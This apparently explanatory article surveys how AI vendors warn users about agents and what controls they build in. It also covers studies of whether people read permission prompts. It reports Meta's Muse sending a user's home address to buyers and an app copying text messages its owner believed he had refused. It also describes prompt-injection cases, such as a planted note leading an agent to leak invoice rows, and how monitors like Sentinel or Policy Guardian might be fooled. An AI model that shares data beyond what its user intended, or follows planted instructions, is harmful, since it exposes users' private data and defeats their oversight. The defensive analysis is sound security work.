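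By default, Cowork also asks before permanently deleting a file. Anthropic warns that this protection, like the folder limit, does not cover computer use. A user who relies on the prompt instead of keeping copies could therefore lose files during computer use, the mode in which Claude has the fewest restrictions.

Anthropic asks users to stop the task and report the behavior if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics, tries to reach unexpected resources or requests sensitive information unprompted. Reporting mostly helps other users, because a vendor that learns of a new attack can update its detectors for everyone. Willison liked this advantage of a centralized service, though he noted that it came too late for the first people attacked. It also depends on someone noticing the attack, and a competent attacker would try to avoid such obvious signs.

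### How the advice changed

In its 2024 caution, Anthropic told developers to have a person confirm financial transactions, agreements to terms of service, and even the acceptance of cookies. It also told them to "always carefully review and verify" Claude's actions and logs.

By February 2026, Anthropic was telling Cowork's users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they hadn't mentioned or a task growing beyond the original request. The November 2026 version has the same wording. The concession is sensible because Cowork writes and runs code for people who mostly can't read it.

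Anthropic still recommends human confirmation of consequential decisions. In the November version, it tells users to switch to "Manually approve" when a task touches sensitive files or accounts, when a tool is new to them, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. Under the 2024 advice, a developer would build the confirmation step into a program once, but now a user has to recognize a risky task before it starts and change a setting. In Claude's Chrome side panel, where automatic approval is the default, if a user forgets to switch, an automated check replaces their own.

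When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it experimental and advised against using it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reported. He recommended giving it the minimum access it needed for a task. OpenAI's tips from that November repeated the advice on minimum access and added that users should watch the agent on sensitive sites. The current tips still cover access, confirmations and explicit instructions but no longer include watching, although Watch Mode remains among the product's controls. OpenAI may have dropped the tip because watching suits an agent that uses a browser tab for ten minutes better than one that works all day.

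Microsoft softened its wording within weeks. In November 2025, it told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. After the December update, it recommended that users read the information and understand the implications. By then it had added the controls for individual agents, which made the product somewhat safer.

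Some of the advice for always-on agents is now written as instructions to the agent itself. OpenAI lets users write Custom Rules that set which actions a dot must ask about. In December 2026, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggested telling it to draft emails but never send them without approval, and to treat a budget as a spending limit, not as permission to buy. Such rules protect well against an agent that misjudges what its owner wants. They are weaker against an attacker if they exist only as text in the conversation, where a planted instruction can compete with them. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts, which doesn't depend entirely on the dot remembering its rules.

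### Sold to handle email, warned off sensitive information

Google's first suggested use for Spark is decluttering the user's inbox. On the same help page, Google advises users to avoid tasks involving information they find sensitive, and to be extra watchful whenever Spark uses connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Most people's inboxes contain something sensitive. A typical use of Cowork also conflicts with its safety advice. Syracuse University lists assembling an expense report from a folder of photographed receipts among Cowork's typical uses, but Anthropic advises against giving Cowork access to financial documents.

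OpenAI's principle of minimum access avoids most of this contradiction. Under it, an agent may read bank statements if its task is to sort them, and the user should withhold everything else. This works well for a single, well-defined task, but not when the agent chooses its own tasks. Engadget described OpenAI's example of a tester who had not charged a publication for some work. The tester's dot noticed, drew up the bill and, with the tester's approval, sent it. Nobody could have worked out the minimum access for that task in advance, because nobody had assigned it. The dot was useful because it already had broad access, and OpenAI advertises connections to more than 4,000 apps.

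Experts disagree about how much access to give agents. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity specialist interviewed by CBS News, would like an agent to take over his administrative work but won't give commercial agents his email, bank details or health records. Lynette Owens, a consumer educator at TrendLife, would let an agent compare prices but not use her credit card. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm, lets agents search his Gmail, and one found several unused subscriptions in ten minutes. He accepts that the agent learns about sensitive family matters, and he gives it strict instructions and monitors it. Fredrikson also allows his agents a fair amount of autonomy, but he monitors them with tools his own company builds, which most subscribers don't have.

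Advice to withhold sensitive information also fails when the agent needs that information to do its job. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* recounts how the YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse made a listing template that included his home address for pickup. Robb expected it to check with him before giving the address to anyone, but he had chosen "allow always", so it sent the address to everyone who made an offer. He could hardly have kept the address from an agent that was arranging pickups, but he needed to understand more clearly what he had approved.

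### Can users be expected to spot an attack?

Willison complains that it is unfair to ask people who don't program to watch for signs of prompt injection. Technical vocabulary is only part of the problem. To recognize a suspicious action, users need to know what the agent would normally do, and new users of a new product don't. Cowork, for example, may open a dozen files for good reasons. Google, writing for the administrators of its workplace products, concedes that malicious prompts "can be difficult for users to spot" because attackers hide them in legitimate-looking emails and documents.

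Willison had made a broader version of the argument about Atlas, writing that letting its agent use logged-in accounts meant delegating security decisions to users, which was "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn to use their machines responsibly. Willison doubted that the average person ever learned to avoid viruses. He thought efforts to stop them had gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do.

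The vendors reply that the advice is only one of several layers of defense, implying that users aren't expected to catch attacks alone. OpenAI lists safety training, automated monitors, sandboxes, attacks by its own testers, rewards for outside researchers, controls in the product and user education. It admits in its current tips that the guidance may not prevent every injection, but says it makes attacks harder. Anthropic similarly describes model training, content classifiers and isolated execution before it gives users any detailed instructions.

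The reply has some merit, because a user who catches one in ten of the attacks that get past the other layers is better than no user. But Willison worries that talk of "defense in depth" creates a false sense of security when no filter stops every attack. A vendor also has a harder time pointing to the other layers when it ranks supervision first, as Google does with Spark, or makes the user responsible for everything the agent does, as Anthropic does at the end of its Cowork article.

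Willison's objection applies much more to some of the advice than to the rest. Users can choose a folder, disconnect an app and make a backup once, calmly, before the agent starts, without having to recognize an attack. Watching for suspicious actions requires them to recognize one at an unpredictable moment, probably while doing something else. The advice to limit access is therefore the fairest, but it also conflicts most with what the products are for.

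In 2025, Microsoft was asking Windows users to understand the security implications for themselves, but it has since put less weight on vigilance. In October 2026, Windows Central reported that Hayete Gallot, who leads the company's security business, had written that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. For businesses, Microsoft now proposes "Guardian Agents" that check every action of every other agent before it happens.

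### How universities pass the advice on

Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, posted in August 2026, condenses the vendors' advice into seven points for university staff. It asks them to connect only the folders a task needs and to use manual approval for sensitive accounts, new tools and anything hard to undo. It also tells them to stop Claude if it opens files or sites they did not mention, rather than giving a general instruction to look for signs of prompt injection.

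Dartmouth also advises staff to check the university's own rules on data sensitivity and, where appropriate, consult their leadership and the data's owner before giving Claude access to a folder. Staff therefore have someone to ask, while a subscriber at home has only a help page. Dartmouth's condensed version of the advice leaves out backups, and it describes Cowork as always asking before permanent deletion, without the exception that Anthropic now makes for computer use. Leaving out that exception may matter little on a campus, because Anthropic doesn't currently offer computer use in Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans.

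In February 2026, while Cowork was still a research preview, Syracuse University kept it disabled for everyone in its Claude Enterprise organization. Its most serious concern was that Cowork's activity did not appear in its audit logs, so the university could not have investigated an incident properly. It also cited the risk of prompt injection, the lack of any way to enable Cowork for only some people, and the chance that users would not understand how much access they were granting.

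Anthropic has since dealt with part of this. It now records Cowork sessions on the web and on phones in its Compliance API, which organizations use to review activity, and lets their administrators stream Cowork events to their own monitoring systems. Syracuse's worry that staff might connect the wrong folder would have applied to any agent with access to files. Yet the university directed those who needed an agent at the time to Claude Code, a closely related product that its audit arrangements already covered.

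## Warnings and controls inside the product

A help page protects only the people who open it, so vendors also build labels, permission prompts and restrictions into the product. A label is a notice that a feature carries a risk, and it doesn't change how the feature works. A permission prompt makes the agent wait until the user allows or refuses an action. A restriction is a limit enforced in software, so the agent can't take a blocked action even if a hostile web page has convinced it to.

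### The "Elevated Risk" label

In February 2026, OpenAI began putting an "Elevated Risk" label on some features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company already gave guidance inside its products and wanted users to see the same guidance everywhere. The label covers a short list of features that OpenAI considers risky because they connect to the network. The only example it gives is internet access in Codex. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index now lists Atlas as retired.

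A developer who wants Codex to look up documentation online has to turn on a setting for "Agent internet access". On the same screen, the developer can choose a list of permitted domains, add others, and limit the HTTP methods (types of web request) the agent can use. A highlighted label warns of the higher security risk. OpenAI says the screen also explains what will change, what could go wrong and when internet access is appropriate. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the label's icon is an exclamation mark inside a shield, and a "Learn more" link often leads to further guidance.

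This screen therefore combines a warning label with a restriction on domains. A developer who skips the warning but permits only two domains still has the protection of a short list, while one who permits every domain has only the warning.

The label is more informative than "research preview" or "beta" because it applies to a single feature and gives a reason, usually prompt injection. It also marks features that OpenAI offers outside its standard warranties. Its main weakness is that a Codex developer sees it when changing the setting but may not encounter a hostile page until weeks later.

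OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". OpenAI makes that decision itself and has named no test or attack rate for it, just as it named none for widening access to Operator. On the help page, it says only that it "may" remove the label once the risks are "reasonably mitigated". It also plans to change which features carry the label. A user who sees no label can't tell whether OpenAI judged the risk to be small or hasn't yet considered that feature.

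### Operator's takeovers, confirmations and watch mode

Operator, the browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025, involved the user in several ways. When a task needed a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, it handed the browser over to the user in takeover mode, and it did not collect or take screenshots of what they typed there. It was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, watch mode required the user to supervise closely enough to catch mistakes as they happened.

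A takeover is hard to do absentmindedly because the user has to carry out the step personally. It also keeps a password away from the agent even if the user isn't thinking about security. A confirmation takes one click, but it helps only if the user compares the proposed action with what they wanted. Watch mode requires the most attention because the user has to follow the whole task. At best, the software can check whether the right tab is open, which doesn't show that anyone is reading it.

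Another weakness of Operator's confirmations was that they depended on the same model that a hostile page might have misled. OpenAI trained the model to request confirmation at critical points, but it might not do so if it treated a planted instruction as the user's own. OpenAI partly addressed this with a separate "monitor model" that checked for suspicious behavior and could pause the task.

When OpenAI moved the agent into ChatGPT in July 2025, it added a terminal for running code and access to apps such as Google Drive, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes. OpenAI kept the confirmations and watch mode, but told users that these measures did not eliminate all risks and that they should still monitor the agent.

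ChatGPT may now show an approval card before it acts in a connected app. Depending on the action and the account, the user can refuse, allow the action once, allow it along with future low-risk actions in the same account, or always allow actions of that kind. A user who chooses "Always allow" approves future actions before seeing them. A saved approval does not override OpenAI's safety protections, and OpenAI may refuse a sensitive action without showing a card.

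Companies that build agents for their own staff get tighter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), actions that write to other systems need human approval by default, though the agent's builder can change this. Administrators can also restrict the values an action accepts. A company could presumably use this to limit which addresses an agent can write to, even if the builder had turned approval off.

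### Approval rules in Dots and Muse

Always-on agents make permission prompts harder to design, because the owner is often away when a question comes up. Besides the Custom Rules that owners write, OpenAI's Dots have built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask, as Engadget reported at the launch. Tom's Guide recommends a rule requiring the Dot to ask before deleting files, canceling services or changing account settings, and to explain whether the action can be reversed.

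These controls vary in strength. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's own payment feature, require the owner's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. But a dot can make approved purchases with a card already saved on a shop's website, so Tom's Guide suggests a single spending rule for all payment methods. It also warns that a privacy instruction to a dot does not restrict what the dot can access. The owner has to disconnect an app to cut off access to it, and even then the dot keeps what it has already learned. Owners currently can't delete a dot's memories one at a time.

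Some restrictions on Dots apply without the owner setting a rule. A dot can sign in to a website with a saved password that the model never sees. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, it works on its own cloud computer, separate from the owner's devices unless the owner connects them. Pausing a dot may not stop its scheduled tasks or work it has handed to Codex, so the owner may have to stop those separately.

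When Meta's agent Muse proposes an action, a separate process called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. This deals with the weakness in Operator's confirmations. Because Sentinel decides when to ask the user, Muse can't simply skip the question if a hostile email misleads it.

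Sentinel could still make mistakes. Meta calls it an agent, which suggests that it relies at least partly on a model's judgment. A clever enough attack might mislead that model too, though the attacker would have to fool both Muse and Sentinel.

Muse's users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A permission to email one buyer until Friday is much safer than a permission to send email, but it protects only users who choose it. Matt Robb's Muse gave out his home address because he had chosen "allow always", so the system worked as Meta intended. Engadget also reported that Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., found that the Muse app on his Mac had copied his text messages although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten was certain he had never agreed, but argued that the design would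 be bad even if he had clicked something without realizing it.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on the same day as the Elevated Risk label. Lockdown Mode addresses only the last step of data theft by prompt injection. It blocks most of the ways an attack could send private data somewhere the attacker can collect it.

Because a request for a live web page can carry private data to an attacker's server, ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode reads only cached (stored) copies of pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing even if hidden text has manipulated the model. Search results may be old or missing as a result.

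ChatGPT has a milder protection of this kind when Lockdown Mode is off. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether an independent index of public web addresses already contains it. An address that an attacker has altered to carry someone's private data almost certainly won't be in the index. If the address isn't there, the agent tries a different site or warns the user before opening the link. When it shows a warning, the protection depends on the user's response, a choice that Lockdown Mode doesn't leave to the user.

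The other limits mostly follow the same logic. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists these changes:

- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary responses or fetch them from the web, since loading an image also sends a request to a server.
- Deep research, in which ChatGPT works through many sources to write a report, is off.
- Agent mode is off.
- Users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its workspace for editing text and code.
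- ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, though it can still work on files that users upload.

The Canvas limit removes a permission prompt. This makes sense as a defense against attackers, because a user who can approve a request can also approve a malicious one.

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks app actions that conflict with its protections and turns off ChatGPT's finance and shopping tools. In workspaces managed by an organization, it does not disable every app automatically, so administrators have to choose which ones remain. OpenAI advises them to leave out any app they don't trust. Even for a trusted app, it advises against allowing write actions unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. For example, a comment on a widely shared document could pass data to anyone who can read the document.

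Even with Lockdown Mode on, hostile text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI also warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, which has its own settings, including a list of permitted domains.

At first, OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode only on its plans for enterprises, universities, healthcare organizations and teachers, where administrators assigned it to members. It said the mode was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and was "not necessary for most users". On June 4, 2026, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. According to Willison, the personal accounts included free ones. Users turn the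 mode on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat.

OpenAI's view of who needs Lockdown Mode is easier to defend on the grounds that the mode removes useful features than on the grounds that other users face little danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT* points out that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. For someone who mainly wants help with recipes and homework, a small chance of data theft may not justify that loss. But people who aren't prominent can also be attacked, since hidden text on a popular page can reach anyone whose agent reads it. OpenAI's description doesn't contradict Willison's inference that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection. Extending the mode to free accounts at least lets people judge their own risk.

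The mode turns agent mode off, which is a more basic limitation for people who use agents. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI can run the agent safely on sensitive data, and it is useful mainly to people who have decided to do without the agent for a while.

### Gemini's layers

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to restrict an agent while leaving it able to work. It follows one task from start to finish, in which a user with a $389 electric bill asks Gemini to check the utility's website and past bills in their email to find out what happened.

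Gemini browses and runs code inside an isolated virtual machine on Google's servers. Classifiers scan emails and web pages for hidden instructions before the text reaches the part of the system that plans the work, and further checks in the model look for attacks the classifiers missed. Google accepts that no detector catches every injection, so it also sets fixed rules, outside the model, on which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. These rules have the same purpose as cached browsing in Lockdown Mode, but they let the agent keep using the live web. That probably makes them easier to get around, since data could still leave through a permitted address.

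Google's Policy Guardian then inspects Gemini's commands, scripts and file changes on the virtual machine before they run. Fixed rules let routine operations through quickly, while a language model compares riskier ones with the user's original request and the work so far. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or tell Gemini to find a safer method. This helps with ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Google gives the example of an agent that tries an overly broad command after an earlier step has failed.

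Just before Gemini changes something on a website or in a connected app, a separate Action Safety Agent compares the user's request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the action. If the consequences are serious enough, Gemini pauses for confirmation, even if the user has already chosen "Always allow" for that site or tool. A check like this might have stopped Muse from sending out Robb's address, if it treated sharing a home address as serious. At a login page, Gemini hands the browser to the user, much as Operator did.

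Google's security teams planted hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages to test whether Gemini would leak data or get around its confirmation prompts. Google says it used the results to strengthen the defenses but gives no success rates, so readers learn how the layers fit together but much less about how well they work. The description also gives the user a smaller role than Google's help page for Spark, which puts active supervision first. In the November account, Google argues that human oversight works in practice only if Gemini doesn't interrupt during routine research.

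### If the user isn't paying attention

A user who clicks "Allow" on every prompt without reading it would lose most of the benefit of the prompts but would still get the full benefit of the fixed rules.

| Control | What the user has to do | Protection left if the user approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated Risk label | Read the explanation and decide | None |
| Operator's takeover mode | Enter the login or payment details | Keeps those details from the agent |
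| Operator's confirmations | Check each significant action | None, beyond a short delay |
| Operator's watch mode | Follow the whole task on sensitive sites | Little, since nobody is there to catch mistakes |
| Custom Rules in Dots | Write the rules, then check each request | Little for any action that the owner approves |
| Muse's Sentinel | Choose permissions and answer some requests | Sentinel can still block an action itself |
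| Lockdown Mode | Turn it on once | Most routes for data to leave stay closed |
| Gemini's outbound link rules | Nothing | The rules still apply |

Approval prompts protect an absent owner quite well, because the agent has to wait for an answer. If the owner of an always-on agent is asleep when a prompt arrives, nothing happens until morning. Prompts work badly when the owner is present but in a hurry, and may approve everything just to dismiss them.

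Lockdown Mode needs no attention from the user once it is on, but OpenAI leaves it off by default. The people least likely to read warnings are also the least likely to find the setting. Gemini's link rules and Sentinel are part of the ordinary product, so they cover these people too.

Restrictions can't replace prompts entirely, however. A rule about outbound data can't determine whether the owner wanted the blue coffee maker or the red one, or whether a friendly email to a former colleague is a good idea. The agent has to ask the owner, and each extra question makes the owner more likely to stop reading the prompts. Meta's executives told Axios that they had this danger in mind, and they let Muse go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized. Google asks mainly about actions with serious consequences. Both companies therefore leave it largely to software to decide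 which actions need a prompt, and if the software wrongly classifies an action as unimportant, the user never sees one.

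## What users do with permission prompts and settings

In 2026, researchers published a good deal of evidence on whether people read permission prompts. Much of it concerns Claude Code, because Anthropic has released figures from its usage records. Independent researchers have also surveyed developers and run experiments with people who don't write software.

### Habituation before agents

Habituation is the tendency to stop reading a warning that appears often and is usually harmless. Security researchers studied it in browsers and phones long before people were supervising AI agents. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a paper about warnings for chatbot users, summarizes the older findings that when a security warning is repeated, people pay less and less attention to it and follow it less often.

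*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the earlier research. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people reflexively accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the design of a security warning strongly affects how well it works, so inattention isn't inevitable.

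These results are a reason to expect problems with agents' permission prompts, but they can't show how serious those problems are. A browser warning is about a stranger's website, while an agent's prompt comes from a tool the user has just given a job to, and the user may already have answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

### Approval and interruption with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much independence people give its agents. The company's researchers analyzed millions of interactions, according to The Greek Courier's repost, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but could see only single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

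At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users with around 10 sessions, as The Decoder also reported. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

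The rise in automatic approval looks like users becoming less vigilant. Someone who has clicked "allow" several hundred times without an accident has learned that the prompts are usually harmless and may stop reading them, after which turning them off is only a small further change.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise Claude as they gain experience. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because each prompt is already a chance to stop. An experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and warns regulators that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

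The interruptions are evidence against the simplest version of the lost-vigilance story, since users who had stopped watching could not interrupt. But they show little about what users were watching for. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer who watches closely for bad design can still miss a command that sends a file to a stranger.

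Users can also interrupt too late to stop an action. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder can finish in less than one second.

The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Many of the new users never became such heavy users, and those who did may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also acknowledges that part of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste.

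Anthropic's data on other companies' agents are consistent with the approval figures. People were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is probably right, and it means that people check least on the tasks that are hardest to follow.

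### Prompts approved, plans rejected

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace manual approval as Claude Code's default for most subscribers. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate on its own is weak evidence that users are careless. Most prompts concern routine commands, and a careful user would allow nearly all of them. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

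Anthropic also reports that when Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. The same users almost never refuse individual commands, which suggests that the format of the request matters.

The difference may have causes other than habituation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people make about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Users have opinions about plans but have mostly delegated the choice of commands, and each instruction they type sets off about ten actions on average. They may also reject a plan just to ask for a better one, whereas refusing a command can stall the work.

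Many users let an agent run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some of these commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter, the program that executes code in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two nearly equivalent, since an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, hardly anyone with a standing rule has a narrow one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

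At some point, 62% of users had either used bypass mode, in which the agent acts without any permission prompts or checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That share isn't directly comparable with the February figure, which counted sessions with full automatic approval and grouped users by experience.

Anthropic's 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear under these settings. People presumably silence the requests they find most routine, so the remaining ones should deserve more thought than average, yet users allow nearly all of them.

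Bypass mode can be sensible on a disposable virtual machine with nothing valuable on it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic does not report how many of its bypass sessions ran in such an environment.

Other evidence suggests that convenience is often the motive. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of the 16 agent users in a study said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Only three read the prompts carefully. The paper assumes that users will behave this way and proposes limiting each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, so that a hasty click grants less access.

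*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. Its title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without prompts. User review played a part in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. Automatic approval did go wrong for some users, but people who have had trouble are more likely to write a report, so these numbers don't measure how often that happens.

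### The swapped prompt

Anthropic ran a controlled study, reported in the same August announcement, to test whether people would notice a dangerous request, which the usage figures can't show. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

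Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful could happen, because only the displayed text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, but allowed six that testers had refused.

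| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, or about 5%. Putting a tester behind the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline among testers, but tiredness or a wish to finish the job could too. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the two percentages come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see it.

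Anthropic designed and published this study while arguing for the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. It called the commands clearly dangerous but did not list them, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

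The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's database was at risk would probably have looked harder. Knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made the testers more careful, or it might have convinced them that the organizers had made everything safe. The study also covered only coding, so it can't show how an office worker would respond to a plainly worded request to send an email.

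None of this seems enough to overturn the main finding. Even if people with something at stake refused three times as many of the commands, they would still approve most of them.

### What developers report about themselves

Independent surveys find the same weakness. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

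One interviewee said that answering every permission request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read each request before approving it and called this exhausting.

However, 76.6% of developers in the same survey said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. In addition, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator rights. If developers behave as they say, a 97% approval rate could still include careful review of the few requests that look alarming. The swapped-prompt study is evidence against that, since its commands were supposed to look alarming.

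Wu and colleagues compared how carefully developers review an agent's code with how carefully they review its actions. The two carry separate risks, because a command can expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, which was not a statistically significant difference from the other developers. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what the agent had done.

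Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how much they approved. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

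The survey can't show that knowledge makes people careless. Its respondents were volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast. Still, the results cast doubt on warnings that are meant to work by informing people, such as the notices on research previews.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before approving.

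### What a prompt lets the user see

Some prompts give even an attentive user too little information to judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the default prompts in ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus as a bare "Allow this action?" that leaves people essentially guessing. In 31 of the reports collected in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

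Hossain and colleagues tested how much improving permission prompts could help. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and it then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal prompt doesn't reveal the problem, which arose several steps earlier.

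They recruited 80 volunteers and gave each one of four prompt designs and 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
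| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the reduction came from showing users more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals slightly further, but that difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the researchers treat their analysis as exploratory.

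The best prompt also took about twice as long to answer as the ordinary one. At 50 prompts a day, that would be 28 minutes of reading instead of 14. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and on average half of the requests were unsafe. Real users see unsafe requests far less often, and the study can't show whether they would still read a longer prompt the fiftieth time.

### People who don't write software

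Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied the kind of agent that Meta and OpenAI now sell to the public. In the study, 113 adults in the US who worked outside the software industry each supervised a simulated personal agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

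Participants who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Most of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not very alarming. Excluding that call, they blocked about two-thirds of the overreach.

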